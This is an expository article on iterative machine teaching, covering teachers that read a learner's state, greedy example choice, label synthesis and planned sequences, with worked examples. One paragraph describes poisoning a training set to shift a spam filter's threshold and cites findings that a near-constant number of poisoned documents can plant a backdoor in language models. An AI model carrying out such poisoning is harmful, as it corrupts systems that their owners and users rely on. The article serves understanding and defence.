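# Iterative machine teaching that reads the learner's state, and what happens when the reading is false

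## What a teacher that watches its learner does

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing training data that will lead a learner to a target model the teacher already knows. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the reverse of machine learning. That is almost literally true, because a learning algorithm takes data and produces a model that fits them, while the teacher starts with the model and looks for data from which the algorithm will produce it. Teacher and learner can each be a person or a program.

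*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this can save on a toy problem. Each item is a number between 0 and 1, labeled 1 if it is at or above some threshold and 0 if it is below. The learner must locate the threshold to within 0.001, and it may choose any threshold that agrees with all the labels it has seen.

If examples arrive at random, the learner needs about 1,000 to locate the threshold to within 0.001, because n examples are spaced 1/n apart on average and the threshold could lie anywhere between the highest example labeled 0 and the lowest labeled 1. An active learner, which picks its own questions, needs about 10, because it can halve the remaining gap each time by asking about the middle. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just below it and one just above, no more than 0.001 apart. For an accuracy of one in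 a million, the random learner would need about a million examples, the active learner about 20, and the teacher still two.

### Why teach a target that someone already has

Zhu and colleagues ask why teaching is needed if the teacher already has the target. They answer that the teacher often has no other way to convey it. For example, a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock cannot copy that ability into a student's head, but can choose which rocks to show the student.

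Engineers face the same difficulty in distillation, where they compress a large model into a small one. The two models have different parameters, so these can't simply be copied, and the owners of many leading models keep them private anyway. The small model has to learn from examples that the large one produces. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) organises this as a course. The method has the large model split a subject such as mathematics into modules, tests both models on each module, and flags a gap wherever the small model's score is more than 30% below the large one's. The small model studies prerequisites first and moves on only when it reaches 90% of the large model's score. If the large model solves 80% of the problems on quadratic functions, a small model that solves 50% has a gap of 37.5%, and it gets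 remedial data until it solves 72%. Small models taught this way kept 94.7% of the large model's performance on DollyEval, a test of instruction following, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

Sometimes the target is a concept that nobody has put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted chess concepts from the internal activations of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They kept the concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that games between humans seemed to lack. Then they showed four grandmasters positions illustrating each concept, along with AlphaZero's continuations. On fresh puzzles after the lesson, the players' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and, only slightly,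 from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. The trial was small, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general.

Attackers can use the same mathematics. Someone who poisons a training set is a teacher with a harmful target. Zhu and colleagues describe a spam filter that keeps adjusting its threshold to the mail it receives. An attacker who knows the algorithm can send emails designed to shift the threshold until certain spam gets through. Having more training data does not protect large models from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. The number of malicious documents they needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can set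 off later, stayed nearly the same across these model and dataset sizes.

### One example at a time

In batch teaching, the teacher hands over the whole set of examples at once, and their order makes no difference. The grandmasters' lesson was close to this, since they studied the puzzles they had just attempted, whatever their answers had been. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that most learning programs change a little after every example, so the teacher can look at the learner before choosing the next example. The teacher's goal is then to get the learner to the target in few rounds.

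Their learner is a linear model. It holds a list of numbers w, its parameters, and answers a question x (another list of the same length) by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, written ⟨w, x⟩. When the teacher supplies the correct answer y, a loss function measures how wrong the learner was. The square loss is ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², half the squared error. The learner then takes a gradient step. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the learner moves its parameters the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets how far:

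new w = w − η · (⟨w, x⟩ − y) · x

Suppose a learner has a single parameter, now at w = 0, with a target of w* = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The teacher shows x = 1 with the correct answer y = 2. The learner's own answer was 0, so its error is −2, and it moves to 0 − 0.1 · (−2) · 1 = 0.2. If the teacher had shown x = 3 with y = 6, the learner would have moved to 0 − 0.1 · (−6) · 3 = 1.8, close to the target. With x = 5 and y = 10, it would have moved to 5, further from the target than where it started. All three examples give correct answers and differ only in how far they move the learner.

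When the learner has more than one parameter, the direction of the update also matters. The update always moves the parameters along x, so an example can correct errors only in that direction. The best example therefore depends on which parameters are currently wrong, which is why the teacher needs to look at the learner. An omniscient teacher sees the learner's parameters and knows its loss function, learning rate and update rule, so before each round it can work out which available example will leave the learner closest to the target.

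The learner's state is what determines its present answers and its next update. For the linear model, the state is w. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that holds one hypothesis h at a time, where a hypothesis is a rule that assigns a label to every item. After each example, the learner moves to a hypothesis that fits every example it has seen so far. Its state is h; the teacher already knows which hypotheses still fit, because it chose the examples.

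A reading is whatever the teacher takes the learner's state to be, regardless of how it got that information, and a report is a reading that the learner supplies. For example, w is a report if the learner sends it on request, but only a reading if the teacher copies it from the learner's memory.

The teacher uses a stopping rule to decide whether the learner has reached the goal. Chen and colleagues stop when h equals the target hypothesis h*, while He and colleagues stop at their 90% mark. Both rules depend on the teacher's reading of the learner, so a mistake in that reading affects when the lessons end as well as their content.

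### How much the teacher can see

Teachers differ a good deal in what they can observe, and the possibilities form a rough ladder.

| What the teacher sees | What it can work out about a linear learner's state |
|---|---|
| All the parameters | The state itself, in every round |
| Real-valued answers, such as 0.73 | The state, given enough well-chosen questions |
| Yes-or-no labels | An approximation, if it also knows the overall size of the parameters |
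| Nothing once teaching starts | Only what it can calculate from the starting state and the update rule |

In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher questions a learner whose parameters it cannot see. Each numerical answer gives one equation in the unknown parameters, so the teacher can determine them all by asking as many independent questions as there are parameters. If the learner returns only a label, the teacher learns just whether the number is above or below zero. Doubling every parameter would leave every label unchanged, so no number of these questions can reveal the parameters' scale.

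The protocol in *Barrier Certificates for Assured Machine Teaching* (2018) covers more than one level of access to the learner's state, since the teacher sees either the learner's current hypothesis or only the label the learner gives to the current item. The lowest level corresponds to what Chen and colleagues call a non-adaptive teacher, which knows where the learner starts but receives no feedback, so it can write out the whole course in advance.

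Most recent work on large models is in the middle of the ladder. Zhang and colleagues train transformers, the networks behind current language models, on the sequences where the network's output is furthest from the correct one. This cut training time by 13% when they fine-tuned language models and by 21% when they trained image models from scratch. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues, 2026) uses the small model's entropy, a measure of how unsure it is about the next token, to decide at which positions in a text the large model should teach it. A version that also selects among vocabulary entries and training samples reduced running time by 70%. Both methods read the learner's outputs but not its parameters. Reading the parameters, the top rung, is less useful for a large network than for a linear model, because the owner can copy out billions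 of parameters but can't tell from them what the network has learned without tools that interpret its internal activations.

How much of the learner's state a teacher can see is separate from how much it knows about the learning algorithm. A teacher may see every parameter but have the learning rate wrong, or know the whole algorithm without seeing any of the state. Zhu and colleagues classify learners by what the teacher knows about the algorithm. The teacher knows a clearbox learner's algorithm in full and assumes nothing about a blackbox learner's, and grayboxes fall in between.

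### What has to hold for this to work

The guarantees for an iterative teacher depend on three assumptions, which the theory usually makes together: the teacher's reading of the learner's state is true, the learner updates by the rule the teacher expects, and acting on the reading does not make it false. Each assumption can fail separately, and the damage depends on which one fails.

A false reading does not always ruin the teaching. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, analyse a teacher that misjudges how plausible the learner finds each hypothesis before the lessons begin. If every estimate is within 20% of the truth, the learner's final error is at most 1.5 times what the teacher aimed for. This worst-case bound holds even for errors chosen on purpose, as long as they stay within 20%, but nothing guarantees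 that a false report will stay within that range.

Mistakes about the update rule look more dangerous. In the same model, Devidze and colleagues show that for any given error in the teacher's estimate of the learning rate, there are problems in which the learner ends up wrong at least half the time, no better than guessing between two labels. Zhu and colleagues give a simple example. A learner fits a line through the origin, and the teacher's target is a slope of 1. The learner uses ridge regression, which shrinks the slope towards zero. From a single point (x, y), it computes the slope xy / (x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the shrinkage. A teacher that assumes λ is 1 compensates by showing the point (1, 2), which would give 2/2 = 1. If λ is really 2, the learner computes 2/3, so the teacher misses the target even though it was right about the learner's state.

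A learner that forgets also departs from the update rule the teacher expects. Liu and colleagues model this in their black-box paper by adding a random disturbance to the parameters after every update. A teacher that knows only the starting state then loses its guarantee of fast convergence, but questioning the learner regularly restores it. Devidze and colleagues recommend something similar when the teacher has the wrong learning rate. In their experiments, most of the harm came through the stopping rule, because the teacher miscalculated the learner's progress, so they suggest measuring progress during teaching. This is sensible, but it compensates for a wrong update rule by making the teacher rely more on its reading of the learner.

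The assumption that a reading stays accurate after the teacher acts on it gets the least attention. He and colleagues take one relevant precaution, drawing the questions that measure the small model from a different part of the data than the material the large model uses to write the lessons. Otherwise the small model could learn the test questions themselves, and its score would rise without any improvement in the skill. This may still happen to some extent, since the remedial lessons continue until the score passes the threshold. Teaching can also make a reading out of date. *Teaching to Learn* (2020) models a learner whose inner biases about which models to prefer shift in response to what the teacher does. A teacher that measured those biases only at the start would be relying on a description that its own lessons had made outdated.

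Honest state access means the teacher's reading matches the learner's actual state and continues to match after the teacher acts on that reading. It does not include access to the learner's update rule. The teacher in the ridge regression example could have had honest state access throughout.

The founding papers mostly assume that the teacher has honest access to the learner's state, because their learner is passive and has no stake in the result. In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu and colleagues say that the student "remains passive" and runs a fixed algorithm on whatever example arrives. The learner in their black-box paper answers questions, but it can answer only with its actual prediction. Chen and colleagues give their learner preferences, but these only rank the hypotheses it might move to next, and the teacher knows them in advance.

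Zhu and colleagues note that the great majority of learners in the field do not expect to be taught and treat the examples as random draws. The exceptions they list include learners that defend themselves against poisoning, and learners that expect a helpful teacher and can therefore manage with fewer examples. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, warns that this second benefit can disappear when the learner is wrong about how the teacher chooses examples. Helpful teaching also assumes that both sides want the lesson to succeed. In the founding models, the learner gains nothing from ending at one target instead of another, so it has no reason to give a false answer.

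## Choosing the next example when the state is visible

In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu and colleagues have the omniscient teacher in each round show the example that will leave the learner closest to the target. This rule is greedy, meaning the teacher looks only one step ahead.

Let g be the gradient of the learner's loss on some example, so that the learner would move from w to w − ηg. The squared distance to the target after this step is

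‖w − ηg − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩

The first term on the right is the squared distance before the step, which is the same for every example. The teacher therefore only has to compare the other two terms, and it picks the example with the lowest value of

η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w*, g⟩

This quantity is the change in squared distance to w*, so a negative value means the learner gets closer. It can't go below −‖w − w*‖², because at that value the learner has reached w*.

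Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example. It has a simple meaning in each of their models when inputs have length 1. In linear regression, it is the learner's squared error. In logistic regression with two labels, it is the square of the probability the learner gives to the wrong label. In a support vector machine, it is 0 if the example is on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare, and 1 otherwise. Difficulty depends on the learner's current parameters but not on the target.

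The other quantity, ⟨w − w*, g⟩, is the example's usefulness. The learner moves along −g and the target lies in the direction w* − w, so usefulness is positive when the step has a component toward the target and negative when it has a component away from it.

Difficulty counts against an example because a long step can overshoot, as the step for x = 5 did in the earlier one-parameter example. Difficulty is weighted by η² and usefulness by 2η, so overshooting matters mainly when the learning rate is high.

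### A pool of three examples

Suppose a learner with the square loss and a learning rate of 0.5 starts at w = (0, 0), and its target is w* = (2, 1). The squared distance between them is 2² + 1² = 5. The teacher has a pool of three inputs, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.8, 0.6), all of length 1. Their correct labels are the target's outputs, which are 2, 1 and 2.2. At the start, the learner outputs 0 for every input.

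| Example | Learner's error | Difficulty | Usefulness | Change in squared distance | Squared distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −2 | 4 | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| b | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 | 4.25 |
| c | −2.2 | 4.84 | 4.84 | −3.63 | 1.37 |

The teacher shows c, and the learner moves to (0.88, 0.66). Picking an example at random would have left an average squared distance of 2.54.

In the second round the learner's errors on a, b and c are −1.12, −0.34 and −1.1. The teacher shows a, which is now slightly better than c, and the squared distance falls to 0.43. The teacher then returns to c for two rounds, which reduces the squared distance to 0.11 and then 0.03. It never shows b in these four rounds, even though the second parameter has to rise from 0 to 1, because c raises both parameters.

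### Most wrong first, or easiest first

Difficulty and usefulness are equal in every row of the table. This follows from the square loss, whose gradient is g = e · x, where e = ⟨w, x⟩ − y is the learner's error. If the label is exactly the target's answer, then e = ⟨w − w*, x⟩, so the usefulness is e² and the difficulty is e²‖x‖². The change in squared distance becomes

−η(2 − η‖x‖²) · e²

For inputs of length 1 and any learning rate below 2, the teacher should show the example that the learner gets most wrong, because it moves the learner closest to the target. By the same formula, an example with ‖x‖² greater than 2/η pushes the learner away from the target, even though the target supplied its label. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and x = 5 exceeds it because its square is 25.

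In this special case the teacher doesn't need to see w, since it can find the largest error from the learner's numerical answers and the correct labels. Liu and colleagues use a related shortcut for a teacher that sees only answers. Their surrogate teacher replaces the usefulness with the learner's loss minus the target's loss on the same example. For a convex loss, this difference is never more than the true usefulness. With exact labels, inputs of length 1 and a learning rate below 1, the surrogate teacher picks the same example as the omniscient teacher. With other losses, the approximation can be poor.

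When Liu and colleagues taught logistic regression to tell handwritten digits apart, however, the order looked like the opposite of starting with the examples the learner got most wrong. The omniscient teacher began with clear, easy digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, and gradually moved to harder ones. Liu and colleagues explain this by the balance between the difficulty and usefulness terms. Gradients are large at the start, so avoiding difficulty matters more, but they shrink near the target, so usefulness matters more there.

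I​t is doubtful that this is the main reason. The learning rate in the MNIST experiment was 0.001, which gives difficulty a weight of one millionth and usefulness a weight of two thousandths. Unless the inputs are very long, usefulness decides almost everything. A likelier explanation is the form that usefulness takes in logistic regression. With labels y of +1 or −1, and p for the probability that the learner gives to the wrong label, it is

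p · (y⟨w*, x⟩ − y⟨w, x⟩)

A learner whose parameters are near zero has p close to ½ on every digit. The most useful digit is then the one with the largest y⟨w*, x⟩, which the target classifies most confidently. Once the learner classifies the clear digits well, its p on them falls towards zero and it learns little more from them, so the teacher moves on to digits closer to the boundary.

*Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. An example's global difficulty is the best possible hypothesis's loss on it, and its local difficulty is the learner's current loss on it. For linear regression, the paper proves that a learner approaches the target faster, on average, with examples of low global difficulty. Among examples with the same global difficulty, it progresses faster, on average, with those of high local difficulty,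 provided its steps are small enough. The proof assumes that labels are as likely to be too high as too low. In the three-example pool, all the labels are exact, so every example has zero global difficulty and only the learner's current error matters.

The distinction matters when some labels are wrong. Suppose the pool has a fourth example, with the same input as b but a label of −3 instead of 1. The learner answers 0, so it gets this example most wrong. A teacher that chooses by error alone would show it, and the learner would move to (0, −1.5), raising its squared distance to the target from 5 to 10.25. An omniscient teacher would calculate that the example's usefulness is −3 and would not show it. Anyone who selects a language model's training data only by the model's loss runs the same risk.

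### When the teacher is sure to beat random examples

In the first round, the greedy teacher can't do worse than one that picks at random from the same pool. After that, their learners are in different states, and being closer to the target is not always an advantage, because the pool may contain no example that helps a learner in that state.

Liu and colleagues give a condition, teaching monotonicity, that rules this out. It holds when the squared distance remaining after the best available example is never larger for a state nearer the target than for one further away. The omniscient teacher then always converges at least as fast as the random one. The proof goes round by round. After the first example, the omniscient teacher's learner is at least as close to the target as the random teacher's, so the condition keeps it at least as close after the second, and the same argument applies to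 each later round.

The square loss meets this condition if the teacher can show any input up to some maximum length. A finite pool may not meet it, and the pool of a, b and c doesn't. Suppose the learner's remaining error is 0.71 in the first parameter and −0.71 in the second, a squared distance of 1. The best example leaves a squared distance of 0.625. If the learner instead starts at a squared distance of 2, with the error exactly along c, showing c leaves only 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so random examples wouldn't necessarily do better with this pool, but nobody can rely on the theorem without checking the pool first.

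Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the learner gets within ε of the target after a number of examples of order log(1/ε). Each extra decimal place of accuracy therefore takes about the same number of additional examples.

The simplest case is a teacher that can construct any input up to a maximum length R. It chooses an input that points along the line between the learner and the target, x = γ(w − w*). The condition is that some allowed γ produces a step that goes towards the target without passing it. If ℓ′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the learner's answer, this requires γℓ′ to be above 0 and no more than 1/η. Each step then removes at least a fixed fraction of the distance. The square loss and the absolute loss both qualify, and the logistic and hinge losses do if the target's parameters have a length of at most 1. (The hinge loss is the one that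 support vector machines use.)

For the learner at (0, 0) with the target (2, 1), a constructed input of length 1 would halve the distance in each round, so the squared distance would fall from 5 to 1.25 to 0.31. If the teacher could use inputs of length 1.41, η‖x‖² would equal 1 and the learner would reach the target after a single example.

A teacher with a fixed pool of examples can push the learner only in the directions that the pool contains. Liu and colleagues measure the pool's richness by its volume. For each direction in which the learner might be wrong, they find the example closest to that direction or its opposite. They score the match by the cosine of the angle, ignoring its sign, so a perfect match scores 1 and an example at right angles scores 0. The pool volume is the lowest of these scores over all directions. It is 1 for a teacher that can construct any input and between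 0 and 1 for a finite pool. The log(1/ε) result also holds for a teacher that can lengthen or shorten the examples in its pool, but a smaller volume means more rounds.

The three-example pool has a volume of 0.71. Its weakest direction is halfway between raising one parameter and lowering the other, where the best example still removes 37.5% of the squared distance. The squared distance therefore falls tenfold in at most five rounds. Without b, the volume drops to 0.32, the guaranteed reduction is only 7.5% per round, and a tenfold fall could take 30 rounds. With a alone, the learner could never correct its second parameter, so the theorem also requires that some combination of the pool's examples can make up the whole difference between the starting parameters and the target.

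In a small experiment in the same paper, Liu and colleagues compared a teacher that could construct any input with one that could only combine 30 random points. Both did equally well with two parameters to teach, but with 70, the 30 points covered too few directions and the second teacher was much slower.

#### How much of the speed comes from the teacher

Random examples can also bring a linear learner to the target at an exponential rate. In 1937, Stefan Kaczmarz proposed a method for solving systems of equations that takes one equation at a time and moves the current guess to the nearest point that satisfies it. Each equation corresponds to a training example, and if the inputs have length 1, the move is the same as the learner's update with a learning rate of 1. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this equivalence and shows that picking the equations at random gives exponential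 convergence on average.

With the square loss and exact labels, a random teacher, like the greedy one, needs only on the order of log(1/ε) examples. In the three-example pool, a random choice removes at least 25% of the squared distance per round on average, so a tenfold reduction takes about eight rounds, compared with at most five for the greedy teacher.

*Convergence Rates for Greedy Kaczmarz Algorithms, and Faster Randomized Kaczmarz Rules* (Nutini, Sepehry and colleagues, 2016) compares choosing an equation uniformly at random with choosing the one furthest from holding, which is the same as showing the learner the example it gets most wrong. With m equations, the guaranteed rate for the greedy choice is no better than the random one in the worst case and m times faster in the best. For a pool of thousands, this could greatly reduce the number of steps, but the speedup is still a constant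 factor and doesn't change the kind of convergence.

Inexact labels cause more trouble for a teacher that picks examples at random than for an omniscient one, which can skip the examples that would push the learner away from the solution. *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm* (2013) describes how, with such labels, the randomised method converges exponentially only to within a certain radius of the solution. Inside that radius, the label errors push the learner about as much as the lessons guide it.

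### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues mostly tested the simplest version of the teacher, which picks examples from a fixed pool and can't rescale them. Their log(1/ε) theorems don't cover this version, so the experiments provide evidence that the theorems don't.

The first tests used artificial data to teach ridge regression, logistic regression and a support vector machine. For classification, the researchers drew 1,000 points for each of two classes from overlapping Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions. Every learner converged much faster with the omniscient teacher than with random examples. The omniscient teacher also consistently beat the surrogate teacher, which receives the learner's answers but not its parameters.

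Liu and colleagues tested the choice of examples separately from their order. They collected all the examples that the omniscient teacher had used and gave them to a new learner at random. This learner was slower than the one that got them in the teacher's order, so the order matters. On a second dataset, with points spread evenly around a circle, a learner given random draws from the teacher's selection still learned faster than one given random draws from the full set, so the selection helps too.

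On MNIST, the team described each image by 24 random features and taught logistic regression to separate 0s from 1s and 3s from 5s. The omniscient teacher was again the fastest. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they first trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images, in the usual way. It had six convolutional layers and reached 83.5% accuracy, and they used its final layer as the target. The teacher then taught a new final layer of 32 × 10 parameters. Test accuracy rose very quickly and could end up higher than with an ordinarily trained layer. This is some evidence that the method works on realistic features, but the part being taught is still a linear classifier, so the experiment doesn't show that a teacher could guide all the layers of a deep network.

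One test used video from cameras worn by four one-year-olds while they played with toys. The omniscient teacher tended to show many similar views of one toy before changing to another, much as the infants had seen them, and the learner converged faster than it did on shuffled frames. Liu and colleagues take this as partial support for the idea that seeing objects smoothly and repetitively, as infants do, helps learning. This is weak evidence about infants, because the resemblance is qualitative and the learner was a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network.

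These results are mostly stated in numbers of rounds, but a round takes more computation with a teacher than without one, because the teacher has to evaluate the whole pool before choosing each example. Nutini and colleagues point out that some pools reduce this work. Showing one example doesn't change the learner's error on any input at right angles to it, so if most pairs of inputs are at right angles, the teacher can keep a list of errors and update only a few each round.

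### Planning the whole route

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the greedy rule isn't necessarily the fastest way to teach. But n examples and T rounds give n^T possible sequences, which is too many to try.

*An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) avoids this search with control theory, which engineers use to steer a vehicle or robot to a given point in the least time. The learner's parameters correspond to the vehicle's position, and the examples correspond to the steering. The teacher can construct any input of length up to 1 and give it any label between −1 and 1, even if the target would give a different answer. The learner uses the square loss with a learning rate of 0.01.

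From three different starting points, the planned sequences reached the target (1, 0) in 151, 153 and 259 steps. The greedy teacher, with the same choice of inputs and labels, took 219, 241 and 310.

The greedy teacher loses time because the learner can't move equally fast in all directions. The label must be higher than the learner's answer to push the parameters away from the origin, but it can't be higher than 1. A longer input lengthens the step for a given error, but it also raises the learner's answer, which shrinks the error. At a distance r of at least ½ from the origin, the best compromise gives an outward step of about η/(4r). At r = 0.8, this is 0.003, while a step towards the origin can be as long as 0.018. The greedy teacher first takes the steps that reduce the distance to the target fastest, which bring the learner onto the line between the origin and the target, but too close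 to the origin. The learner can then move outwards only slowly. The planned route gives up some early progress to avoid this, and it uses inputs of the maximum length throughout.

The gap widens when the points are further from the origin. Lessard and colleagues also tried a third method, which always moves the learner in a straight line towards the target, as far as the limits allow. In each of these tasks, the directions to the start and to the target are at right angles.

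| Distances of the two points from the origin | Planned | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| 4 and 2 | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| 8 and 4 | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| 16 and 8 | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

The paper lists the point nearer the origin as the start, but it must be the target. With labels of at most 1, the learner's squared distance from the origin can grow by only about 0.005 per step, so moving from a distance of 8 to 16 would take more than 38,000 steps. If the learner instead moves from 16 to 8, the numbers fit the explanation above. The straight-line method beats the greedy one in every row, even though it often makes less progress on a given step.

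To find the shortest sequence, Lessard and colleagues use a numerical solver to check whether any sequence of T steps reaches the target, and search for the smallest T that works. They also proved that, when steps are very small, some optimal route always stays in a single plane containing the starting point, the target and the origin. The problem is therefore two-dimensional however many parameters the learner has, which makes the search practical even with thousands of them. Even so, a plan of 2,570 steps took about five minutes to compute on a laptop. An approximation that treats the learner's movement as continuous took about two seconds, but turning its answer back into separate examples is not easy.

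A planned sequence is a fixed list of examples, so small numerical errors can build up until the learner is no longer where the plan assumes. The greedy teacher avoids this problem because it starts afresh from the learner's actual state in each round. Lessard and colleagues suggest combining the two by computing the route in advance, then watching the learner and choosing examples that keep it on the route.

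Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, extend planning to two-layer neural networks with a very large number of inputs. They track a few summary numbers, such as how closely the learner's weights line up with the target's, rather than every parameter. As the number of inputs grows, the random variation in these summaries disappears, so a planner can predict them with ordinary differential equations and choose the best schedule for the whole of training. The schedule can set things like the learning rate or the order of tasks, but not each individual example. They also note that choosing the setting that is best for the current step can work much better than keeping it constant, but doesn't generally give the best final result.

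### Writing the label instead of choosing the example

A teacher can also choose the label instead of the input. In *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the teacher draws an input at random, as in ordinary training, and then calculates the label that will bring the learner closest to the target. This avoids scanning the pool.

For the square loss, the calculation is short. The learner can move only along x, so the best it can do is to remove all of its error in that direction. Its step is −η(⟨w, x⟩ − y) · x, and this removes the whole error if the label is

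y = (1 − λ)⟨w, x⟩ + λ⟨w*, x⟩, where λ = 1/(η‖x‖²)

The first part contains the learner's current prediction and the second contains the target's answer, so the teacher can't write the label without a reading of the learner. If that reading is wrong, the error goes into the label itself. When a teacher only selects from a pool of correct examples, a wrong reading leads to a poor choice, but the example is still correct.

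In the three-example pool, η‖x‖² is 0.5, so λ is 2. Suppose the first random draw is c. The learner predicts 0 and the target predicts 2.2, so the teacher labels c as 4.4. The learner moves to (1.76, 1.32), and the squared distance falls from 5 to 0.16. With the correct label, 2.2, it would have fallen to 1.37.

Liu and colleagues interpret the formula as a course that goes from easy to hard. The learner's own prediction is the easiest label, since the learner already gives it, and the target's answer is the hardest. As the learning rate falls, λ rises and the label moves from the first towards the second. This description fits only while λ is below 1. Once η‖x‖² drops below 1, λ exceeds 1 and the label goes past the target's answer, as it did with 4.4. At a learning rate of 0.001 and inputs of length 1, λ is 1,000, and the label would differ from the learner's prediction by 1,000 times the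 actual error. The paper therefore also considers teachers that must keep the label within a distance r of the correct one or of the learner's prediction. For classification, the label may have to be a valid set of probabilities or a single class.

When the label is one number, changing it is equivalent to changing the learning rate for that example, because it changes the length of the step but not its direction. Liu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a teacher can get exponential convergence without knowing the target parameters by adjusting the label until each step reduces the loss by enough. Some of the benefit of label synthesis therefore comes from choosing the step length well. Label synthesis can do more when the label is a list of numbers, as in classification with many classes, because the teacher can then adjust the step separately for each output.

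In the linear regression experiments, label synthesis with r = 2 converged faster than selecting examples. For logistic regression, synthesis with unrestricted labels was about as fast per round as selection and took much less computation. The researchers also taught a two-layer neural network to separate 3s from 5s, choosing labels that reduced the distance to the target in both layers together. Unrestricted labels did far better than selection there. When the teacher had to give each digit a definite class, most of the digits it deliberately mislabeled were ones people would find ambiguous.

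Liu and colleagues also trained teachers to look further ahead when writing labels. Looking 100 steps ahead was only slightly better than looking 20 ahead, a much smaller gain than Lessard and colleagues got from planning, possibly because the inputs arrive at random and leave the teacher less to plan.

The fastest method in most of these tests combined the two approaches. The teacher first selects the best example with its correct label, then rewrites the label. With the square loss and inputs of length 1, this is exactly the greedy version of Kaczmarz's method. Because it is greedy, it can take more rounds than necessary, as the three-example pool shows. The teacher starts with c, because the learner gets it most wrong, and then needs b and a to reach the target, which takes three rounds. Starting with a and a label of 4 would have left a squared distance of 1 after one round instead of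 0.16, but b with a label of 2 would then have taken the learner from (2, 0) to exactly (2, 1), reaching the target in two rounds.

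## Deciding whether reading the state is worth it

The omniscient teacher usually beats a random one, but this doesn't prove that it has to watch the learner, because it also chooses its examples, which the random teacher doesn't. Chen and colleagues isolate the benefit of watching by comparing an adaptive teacher with a non-adaptive one. Both choose their examples and know the target, the learner's starting hypothesis and how the learner updates, but only the adaptive teacher sees the learner's new hypothesis after every example. The adaptivity gain is how many fewer examples the best adaptive teacher needs than the best non-adaptive one, counting each teacher's worst case.

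### When the teacher can calculate the state

Chen and colleagues point out that the adaptivity gain is zero for the gradient learner in *Iterative Machine Teaching*. The learner's update rule is deterministic, so a teacher that knows the rule and the starting parameters can compute the updates itself. With the pool of three examples, it could have chosen the whole sequence before the first lesson. Reading the parameters in every round would have led it to the same examples.

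The omniscient teacher is defined partly by its ability to see the learner's parameters, but if it knows everything else, it needs to see them only once, at the start.

Lessard and colleagues describe the same choice in the language of control theory. One can steer a system by computing a feedback policy, which gives the best action for every state the system might be in, or by computing a single sequence of actions from the known starting point. A policy is usually much harder to compute, and for a deterministic learner it reaches the target no sooner than the best sequence. The greedy teacher looks at the learner in every round, yet it did worse than their planned sequences.

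### Learners that keep a version space

Most of the theory of adaptivity concerns learners that hold one hypothesis at a time. A version-space learner always picks its next hypothesis from its version space, the set of hypotheses that fit all the examples so far. Chen and colleagues describe this choice with a preference function σ(h′; h), which scores each possible next hypothesis h′ given the current hypothesis h. The learner moves to the hypothesis with the lowest score and may break ties in any way.

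If the threshold task uses the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the target is 7, a learner with no preferences needs two examples, 6 labeled 0 and 7 labeled 1. A learner that always prefers the lowest threshold that fits needs only the first example.

For both learners, the next hypothesis depends only on the version space, which the teacher already knows, and not on the current hypothesis. Chen and colleagues prove that the adaptivity gain is zero for all learners whose preferences don't depend on the current hypothesis. Balbach and Zeugmann (2011), in *Teaching Randomized Learners with Feedback*, make a similar point about the case where the teacher knows only that the learner's hypotheses fit the examples. Seeing such a learner's current hypothesis doesn't help the teacher predict the next one. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, allow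 the preferences to change with the version space. If the preferences still don't depend on the current hypothesis, the teacher can prepare an optimal sequence in advance.

Another learner moves to the nearest threshold that fits. If it starts at 2, the example 6 labeled 0 moves it to 7. Its preferences are local, meaning that they depend on its current hypothesis, but the gain from reading its state is still zero because only one threshold is nearest and the teacher can work out which.

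This illustrates Chen and colleagues' finding that reading the learner's state can help only if the learner's preferences are local and include ties. If the preferences aren't local, the teacher doesn't need to know which hypothesis the learner holds, and if there are no ties, the teacher can calculate the hypothesis without reading the state.

Local preferences can still make teaching faster when the teacher doesn't observe the learner's state. Mansouri and colleagues study a class of ten hypotheses about five items. When the learner's preferences ignore its current hypothesis, some targets take at least two examples. With suitable preferences that use both the current hypothesis and the version space, every target takes only one example, so the teacher has no later example to adapt.

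### Removing a surplus rectangle

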